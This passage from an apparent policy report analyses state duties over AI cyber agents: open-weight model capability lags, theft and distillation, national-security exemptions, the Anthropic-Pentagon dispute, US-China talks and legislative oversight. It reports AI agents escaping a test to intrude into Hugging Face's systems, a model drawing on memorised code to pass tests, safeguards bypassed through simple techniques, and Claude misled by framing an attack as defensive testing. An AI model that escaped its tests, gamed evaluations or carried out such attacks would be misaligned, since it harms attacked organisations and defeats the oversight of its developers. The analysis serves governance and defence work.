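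OpenAI's timeline would provide unusually good evidence on this point. On 5 July the company knew that something had compromised a system used in its tests. If the law had required OpenAI to suspend cyber tests and call in an inspector after discovering this, the company might not have resumed them on 7 July, and the agents might not have reached the internet the next day. France could not be certain of that, since an inspector might have approved the restart. But it could identify a specific rule, a date and a probable effect, which is much stronger than a general complaint that the United States regulates AI too lightly.

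A duty to warn would be even easier to apply. Albania was at fault in the Corfu Channel because it knew about the mines and gave no warning. A home state could meet the most basic part of the duty with little effort by requiring developers to report escapes immediately and passing each report to the government of any affected country. In the Hugging Face case, a warning on 19 July would have come too late to prevent the intrusion, but the victim could have found and closed the remaining access sooner. In Anthropic's cases, a warning was the only way the victims would learn that anything had happened.

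Due diligence works better against state C, whose servers carried the attack on D's hospitals. C did not train the model and had no reason to suspect anything until D told it. Once D sends C the server's address and evidence of the attack, C knows about a serious and continuing harm and can probably end it by ordering the hosting company to disconnect one customer. If C refuses without a good reason, it has done almost exactly what the UN norm describes. A diplomatic request may still be too slow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much of their work over a weekend, and a request may take longer than that to reach the right office.

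In the version where B's agency attacks, A's position depends partly on where the model runs. If B uses it through the company's servers in A, the operation passes through A's territory, and A may have to act once it learns of the misuse. If B has stolen the model and runs it elsewhere, there is no activity in A for A to stop. D would then have to argue that A should have made the company guard the model better. That argument relies on a duty to regulate in advance, which is the more contested form of the duty.

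### What would settle the question

The International Law Commission may eventually clarify the law. It added due diligence to its programme in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a barrister from New Zealand, to lead the work. Her first report appeared in 2026, and the General Assembly's legal committee was due to discuss it from 26 October. She has asked governments for examples of their practice for her next report. *Due diligence in international law*, the Commission's guide to the topic, still lists the final outcome as work in progress.

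The cyber dispute probably depends on a question Ridings asked in a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast. She asked whether the climate opinion allows for a general customary duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or only confirms that due diligence is a standard attached to other duties. A general duty would cover A's AI companies without any special cyber rule. If due diligence is only a standard, D must still find a rule for it to attach to. Oyarzábal warns against simply copying environmental law into other fields, and recalls that an earlier International Law Association study group stopped its work because it lacked a workable method for comparing the fields.

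Governments could settle the matter faster than the commission. The most useful evidence would come from a real dispute. If a European government told the United States that an escaped test breached a legal duty, and the United States defended its supervision of the company without denying the duty, that exchange would be stronger evidence than another decade of general statements. The reasons states give for their own laws would matter too. A statute on AI testing is weak evidence of international law if its sponsors want only to protect their own citizens, but much stronger evidence if the government says it also has a duty to other states to impose the rules.

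A red-line treaty would settle the question for its parties, and its wording could also affect states that don't join. If the parties "reaffirm" that every state must prevent its developers' agents from attacking other countries, D could cite the treaty against a state that never joined. If they merely "undertake" to prevent such attacks, that state could reply that the duty was new and it had not accepted it. Governments that doubt the existing duty will probably insist on the second wording, and D might reasonably demand the first in exchange for accepting a weaker inspection clause.

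## Whether duties on a few companies can still contain the capability

A home state can supervise only the companies it can reach, and this protects D's hospitals only while few other people have a model as good at hacking as theirs. The easiest way to get such a model is to download one, so several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private.

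### How far open-weight models trail

The most detailed public comparison is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The British institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking weak cryptography. The easiest tasks were at the level of a technically minded novice, and the eight hardest normally require an expert with ten years' experience.

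AISI also tested the models on long simulated intrusions. The main one, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. It covers about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per run.

For each open-weight model, AISI then found the older closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. Others have made similar comparisons. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's testers at CAISI, covers a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which is known abroad as Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports a joint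 British and American test of Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

| Open-weight model | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, narrow tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber capabilities | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated intrusions | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, "The Last Ones" | More than 7 months |
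| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry, Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

In AISI's earlier tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months, so it seems to be shrinking. It is still longer for hacking than for AI in general, where Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months.

The simulated intrusions are closer to a real attack on a hospital than the narrow tasks are, although the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, general improvements in AI agents could close the gap without any new cyber training.

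The lag also depends on how reliable a model the attacker needs. Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts in July, a little over three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But Mythos Preview finished it six times in ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal who can attack hundreds of hospitals, but probably not for a spy agency with a single target.

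Some benchmarks suggest almost no lag, though memorised code may inflate the scores. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular, which also tests Anthropic's models. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it had memorised in about 80 percent of the successful runs that the researchers examined. Closed models do this too. On 13 multistage attacks, where memory should help less, GLM-5.3 completed only three at least once, though this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

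Meanwhile, closed models have moved ahead again. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every completed run. The network has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model involved in July's escapes, never solved it.

### Copying and theft

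A company can also narrow the gap by distillation, training its model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

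In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The cyber evidence fits the second view somewhat better. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so at least some of its skill came from Z.ai's own work. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 performed so poorly at writing exploits. That would make sense if American models had refused to write exploits for the public, leaving rivals few examples to copy.

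This dispute affects what developer duties can achieve. A law that made American companies detect and block distillation would lengthen the lag if Chinese companies are catching up mostly by that method, but it would achieve little if they can teach their models to hack without it.

Attackers can also steal a restricted model or misuse someone's access to it. The group behind the GTG-1002 campaign got Claude to help by presenting the work as defensive testing. Even the National Security Agency apparently could not protect its EternalBlue exploit from theft.

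Every additional trusted user also adds some risk. If each of the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing had a one-in-400 chance of losing control of its access in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so that year would be about 39 percent. Anthropic could cancel a stolen login, but it would have no way to recall the model's parameters if those were stolen.

### What a state can build for itself

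Very few governments could train a leading model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that staying at the frontier costs two to three and a half times more each year, and that two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Epoch AI finds a similar concentration by counting imported chips. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

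But State B does not need to train anything. Woodward and Rogoyski think that countries that could never train a model could still run one on domestic machines. AISI estimated that a full run at its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

An attacker can make up for a weaker model with skilled staff. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes experiments in which an assisted set-up found all nine targets, while a model working alone found none. The assistance took months of expert work, so restrictions on the best models may still hold back an ordinary criminal. But according to the paper, state-aligned groups already have such experts, and anyone can reuse their software once someone publishes it. Duties on developers are therefore likely to delay criminals more than intelligence agencies.

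### How much time a duty buys

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview for selected defenders on 7 April 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, according to Axios, held back the parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compare GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview. They used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but GLM-5.3 also refused none of Irregular's tasks.

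Defenders therefore had a little under five months, and Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A legal duty would have added nothing in this case, because Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily. A duty gives defenders time when a company would otherwise have released the model to everyone.

If the law stops such a release, attackers must wait until a developer the law doesn't cover publishes an equivalent model or someone steals the restricted one. If the equivalent arrives after T years and thefts happen at an average rate of h per year, the average wait is (1 − e^(−hT)) / h years.

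The table uses AISI's lags of four and seven months for the case where only the United States adopts the duty. The other inputs are guesses: one successful theft every two years (h = 0.5), three months for defenders to find and fix vulnerabilities and install the patches, and 18 months for a developer outside both the United States and China to catch up.

| Who adopts the duty | Wait without theft | Average wait with theft | Left after three months of repairs |
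|---|---|---|---|
| United States, with a 4-month lag | 4 months | 3.7 months | 0.7 months |
| United States, with a 7-month lag | 7 months | 6.1 months | 3.1 months |
| China only | None, unless American companies hold back by choice | None | None |
| Both | 18 months | 12.7 months | 9.7 months |

If only one country adopts the duty, the effect depends on which country it is. An American law would delay attackers by roughly the length of the lag. A Chinese law alone would not delay them at all if an American company released its stronger model without safeguards. But because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, a Chinese law would still be valuable while American companies guarded their models voluntarily.

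The table also shows that theft matters more as more countries join. Defenders lose only a few weeks to theft under an American law but more than five months under a joint one, because a theft has more time to happen. A treaty between the two countries would therefore need strict rules on how companies guard their models as well as on when they may release them. The 18-month figure also depends on developers not moving to a haven outside the treaty.

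### Whether the delay is worth having

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. If the lag lasts, defenders with early access get another few months to prepare each time a closed model gains a new ability. This is a good answer to the objection that any single capability will spread anyway.

The delay helps organisations much less if they are slow to install fixes. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet shipped to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. A fix can help attackers until users install it, so a hospital that updates twice a year may gain nothing from a four-month head start.

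Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this as a race between defenders and attackers. If both have random waiting times with constant rates, defenders finish first with probability μ / (μ + λ), where μ is the rate at which they deploy protection and λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute. Commey's illustrative value for μ is 2.5 per year, or about five months on average. Defenders then win 45 percent of the time if attackers take an average of four months, and 59 percent if they take seven. Speeding up hospitals' deployment of protection would help as much as slowing attackers by the same factor, because the probability depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

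Restriction can even help attackers relative to defenders if attackers find substitutes faster. A spy agency, for example, would probably find one faster than a small hospital would. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing parameters with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31 percent, and permanent control in 18 percent. These shares changed considerably when Commey widened or narrowed the assumptions, so they support the conclusion that no policy is always best more than they support openness.

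Critics also doubt that the danger justifies the effort. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should put more effort into securing their systems. Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stands by that argument but says he is nervous about it.

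October's disclosures don't settle the question, because defenders may have found the disclosed flaws first. Lawfare's advice is sound, but securing old systems takes time, which a delay provides. A duty on developers seems worth having if it gives defenders early access and governments use the delay to repair public systems. It would be hard to justify if it also kept the tools from defenders.

### Binding the computing providers

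Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, so a government could also place duties on the companies that rent out computers to run it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train large models that could help with malicious cyber activity.

This works best for training, which needs thousands of chips for months and is hard to hide from the company that owns them. Running a model is harder to police. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, just storing them would take about 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most criminals would have to rent those processors, and the provider could check who they were. But as Commey notes, one of OpenAI's open-weight models fits on one of these processors, which a small business could buy.

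A provider would also struggle to recognise an attack, because a run that costs $46 looks like ordinary business. Inspecting what customers do with their rented machines would seriously intrude on their privacy. The most practical duties are probably to verify large customers, keep records and disconnect a server quickly after a credible warning.

In the hospital case, such duties would give D someone to call in state C, where B's agency rented its servers, and would make it harder for the agency to rent under a false name. But B could avoid the duties by using its own machines. Chips, like the leading developers, are also concentrated in the United States and China, so a duty on providers would still depend on those two countries.

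### Measurements still missing

The most informative test would be to run each new open-weight model on Zero Energy and record when one first solves it and when one first solves it in most attempts. If that happens within seven months of GPT-6 Astra's release, the lag has not grown even on better-defended networks. AISI should also give open-weight models the specialised software that a skilled attacker would build, since it did not do so in July and thinks its results slightly understate what those models can do.

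Governments could help settle the distillation dispute by checking whether rivals are quicker to match the abilities American companies offered to the public than those only vetted users could see. If rivals match the restricted abilities just as quickly, copying cannot be the main reason they catch up.

The largest gap in the evidence is how quickly defenders install fixes. Glasswing's total of 10,000 vulnerabilities does not show how many hospitals had patched them by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3. If half of hospitals need more than seven months to install a critical fix, a duty adopted by the United States alone would come too late for that half. If most need less than one month, even a four-month lag would protect them from the flaws that defenders find early.

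## Whether governments would accept limits on their own use

Duties on developers are likely to delay intelligence agencies less than they delay criminals. A rule on the states that use these systems would bind the agencies directly, but it needs the consent of the governments it would restrain. Other states also need a way to check whether those governments comply.

### Exemptions already on the books

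Under Article 2(3), the European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the purpose, not the user, so it also covers a contractor that runs an AI agent for an intelligence service. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe probably keeps its duties under the Act even if an intelligence agency is a customer, but the agency has none when it turns that model into an agent and uses it to attack a foreign hospital.

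California's SB 53 addresses autonomous cyberattacks more directly. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers sufficiently harmful cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A large developer must therefore consider what a criminal or a foreign agency might do with its model, but not what the National Security Agency might lawfully do with it.

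The Pentagon exempts cyber capabilities from its own directive on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them. The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", and the original 2012 version had a similar exemption. A drone that picks its own targets may therefore need a senior review that the directive does not require for an AI agent that picks its own targets inside a power company's network.

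The Pentagon's exemption is the best evidence of what a government would refuse, because the Pentagon chose it freely, as did the governments that kept national defence out of the Council of Europe's convention. Lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento had little choice, since the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states and an American state has little constitutional power over federal agencies. The Pentagon's directive also gives supporters of a red line some encouragement. In it, a powerful military accepted a review procedure for physical weapons without any treaty, and the Pentagon could extend that procedure to cyber agents by deleting one phrase.

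### Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon

If governments won't limit themselves, a developer might try to limit them through the contract of sale. Anthropic tried this in early 2026, after winning a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. It sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

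Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both limits in a public statement in February. He argued that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a person involved. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, because the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have addressed his concern.

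The government argued that the law already limits the armed forces and that a supplier should not have a veto over their operations. This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an army cannot rely on a tool that its maker might withdraw during an operation.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on American systems. It issued two designations under different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

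On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, as HSF Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Under the majority's reasoning, officials can treat a developer's control over its model as a security risk if that control is enough to enforce a limit on government use. But a developer that gives up control can't check whether the government is keeping to the limit, particularly on a classified network. The California ruling doesn't solve this problem, because it protects a company from punishment for its views but does not oblige the Pentagon to buy on the company's terms.

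The Pentagon also has other suppliers. *AI-Cyber Operations* (Bearman, 2026) describes its deals with eight AI companies. If every frontier developer insisted on the same contractual limit, the government could not escape it by changing supplier, and a statute requiring developers to insist on it would make the limit stronger still. But Congress would have to pass that statute, so the limit would no longer come from the developers.

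Anthropic's two terms would also not have covered most of what the red line prohibits, because neither concerned cyberattacks on other countries. An agent that disabled foreign hospitals would have violated them only if it counted as an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon's directive excludes cyber capabilities from that category. Bearman cites reports that the National Security Agency has used Anthropic's Mythos for offensive work. A developer that won the same terms might therefore still have its model used to attack foreign networks.

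### Conditions instead of a prohibition

Bearman wants the US government and AI companies to work together on cyber operations, because America's adversaries will not wait and the government is unlikely to either. The article proposes eight guardrails for the August programme that lets vetted companies hack foreign criminal groups. Among other things, officials would test and certify AI systems before companies used them, notify Congress of the certification, and require logs. If an agent exceeded its limits, the government would have to tell the congressional committees for defence, intelligence, justice, homeland security and foreign affairs what it knew, and be as open as possible with the public.

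Bearman would relax these conditions as techniques for controlling AI agents improve, so they are not a red line. They also apply only to private companies that work for the state, so an intelligence service could avoid them by running the agent with its own staff. Even so, governments are more likely to accept these conditions than a prohibition, which would require them to give up fully autonomous operations. An analysis of AI agents and cyber competition in Just Security concludes that such operations would be "extraordinarily valuable" to states.

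### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The official talks between the United States and China began with the use of AI by people outside government. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work on best practices to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to the news site Domino Theory. Pursuing that aim would put duties on companies and leave both governments free to use the models themselves.

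In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The Americans kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The presidents then met in Washington. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), but each government published a summary of what they had settled.

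The U.S. and Chinese summaries quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the two countries would speed up work on military crisis communications. Nothing in these texts restricts how either government may use AI agents.

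Bessent was a little more specific on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report says Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A week after Bessent's remarks, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

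The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The mood was warm, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

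The following day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the closest the two governments have come to limiting their own use of AI in cyber operations. It goes further than the November 2024 statement, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

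It is still weak evidence of consent, because it is one official's account of a conversation and "involved" could mean only setting an agent's goal. An operation by a civilian intelligence service, such as China's Ministry of State Security or the CIA, might not count as a military decision.

Few of the Americans who favour talks want more than this. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), writing for Brookings, recommend a modest exchange of technical practice on shared risks, including cyber threats, and advise against anything like arms control. They also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled when the two sides sent different kinds of people. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts hotlines and voluntary norms but advises negotiators to avoid binding commitments "at all costs", since China might not reciprocate.

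*How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) reports similar views from two specialists, given in July. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on US-Chinese cyber discussions for more than a decade, said that trust was low and that only a major incident would force an agreement. Graham Webster of Stanford University noted that each country could already do the other enormous damage by hacking. He thought the two countries were more likely to agree about criminals and terrorists, because AI makes these groups more dangerous to both.

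The United States and China agreed to limit their own hacking in September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye found in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline began in mid-2014, before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The agreement also required little change from the United States, which maintained that it did not steal secrets for its companies. A limit on autonomous agents would be harder to accept because both governments want to use them.

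### Testing a model and watching a spy agency

A government that doubts its rivals will comply may refuse a limit it would otherwise accept. The three possible duties differ greatly in how well an outsider could verify compliance.

| Duty | What an outsider could examine | What the outsider might miss |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer | The model, before release and as often as necessary; the company's security and test logs | A model the company never submits; what a customer or thief does with it later |
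| On the home state | Its laws, its regulator's staff and the regulator's inspection reports | Informal deals with companies, and weak enforcement hidden by secrecy |
| On the deploying state | Traces in the victim's network, usually after the attack; the agency's records, if the government hands them over | Operations nobody notices, and who approved the target |

A tester can check whether a developer complies with a capability bar by running the model ten times on the same simulated network, and another laboratory can repeat the test. An inspector can judge fairly easily from public documents whether the home state has met its obligations, provided the state acts through published law. A foreign inspector would have learned very little from the unpublished order against Fable 5.

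Limits on a state's use of autonomous cyber agents would be much harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union could monitor missile limits partly because they could count silos in satellite images. A cyber agent is software that an agency can copy in seconds and store anywhere, so in practice investigators would have to wait for an attack and then trace it back to its source.

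The wording of the rule affects how many breaches can be proved. In an invented example, a state attacks hospitals 20 times in a year. Victims notice half of the attacks, and investigators trace a third of those to the state. If the rule forbids states to disable hospitals, that leaves about three provable breaches. If it forbids them to do so without human approval of the target, and investigators can prove the lack of approval in only one traced case out of ten, that leaves about one provable breach every three years. Each extra fact a victim must prove leaves more violations unproven. A prohibition on certain results is therefore easier to check than a rule about autonomy.

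The new incident channel depends on governments reporting their own failures, so it is no check on one that meant to attack.

### Telling the legislature

Someone inside the deploying state could see the records that foreign investigators cannot. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber deployment. A country could adopt this rule without a treaty.

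The duty would cover offensive systems that can start operations without real-time human approval of each engagement and that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had established internally who deployed and commanded the system, and had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also describe the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee could then question the technical reviewers in closed session and publish a summary with the secrets removed. Malik and colleagues expect officials to find it harder to keep up a false account under repeated questioning than to file a false notice, but they know of no direct test.

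They looked at oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today.

| Country | Obstacle, according to Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Britain | The committee may examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not ongoing. |
| Australia | The statute excludes particular operations, whether past, present or planned. |
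| France | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them. |
| Germany | The panel oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units. |
| India | The defence committee has no legal right to classified briefings. |
| United States | The intelligence committees could receive notice of covert action, but military operations follow different rules. |

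These obstacles all arose because governments gave legislators access to secrets on the understanding that legislators would not interfere with operations in progress. Malik and colleagues suggest building on Canada's law, which lets a minister block the review of an ongoing activity. The minister must give reasons, and the block ends when the activity does. They would add a duty to hand over the authorisation record at the start.

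Section 395 of Title 10 of the US Code already requires the Pentagon to give the defence committees written notice within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation". That category includes offensive operations outside acknowledged hostilities that carry a significant risk of side effects or retaliation. The paper is therefore mistaken in contrasting the Pentagon's quarterly briefings on cyber operations with the written notice it must give within 48 hours of a mission to kill or capture a particular person, and Congress has less to change than the paper implies. Congress could require the existing notices to state whether an autonomous agent chose the targets, and could count the 48 hours from when officials authorise the operation.

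OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about three days in July, so an AI agent's attack on a hospital could also be over before the seventy-two-hour notice was due. The rule would create a record and might make officials more careful, but it would rarely let legislators stop an attack. An executive could also avoid the duty by never making the internal findings that trigger it. Malik and colleagues recognise this and would have the authorisation itself trigger the duty.

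A larger problem is that the rule would bind rivals unequally. Malik and colleagues find no Chinese institution with a comparable mandate. If both governments promised to keep humans in control, Congress might expose an American breach, but nobody in Beijing could expose a Chinese one. Opponents in Washington would certainly raise this objection. It is a fair reason not to rely on legislatures to police a treaty, but a weak reason to keep Congress from knowing what its own government's agents are doing.

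### Conduct that would count as acceptance

Published orders would be better evidence than summit remarks. If the Pentagon removed the cyber exemption from Directive 3000.09, or issued a similar rule for cyber agents, it would be accepting delays and restrictions that its officers would notice. An equivalent Chinese order would mean more if Beijing published enough of it to show which services it covered. A joint text that named cyber operations and defined "involved" would also turn Bessent's account of the Shenzhen conversation into wording that each government could quote against the other.

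The first serious use of the incident channel will also be informative. A warning about a company's escaped agent would show that the two governments can cooperate on regulation. Either government would find it much harder to admit that an agent run by its own military had entered the other's network by mistake. Britain took a step towards this kind of admission when its AI Security Institute published a report on its own agents' attempts to deceive real people, though that was a research test and no secret operation was at stake.

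The strongest evidence of whether a government accepts a limit may come from how it defends itself after an attack. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within that rule. A state accused by another of letting an AI agent choose a hospital as a target might reply that an officer approved the target or that the agent malfunctioned, and either reply would accept that it needs an excuse. If it replied instead that the freedom it gives its agents is its own affair, it would be rejecting the limit.
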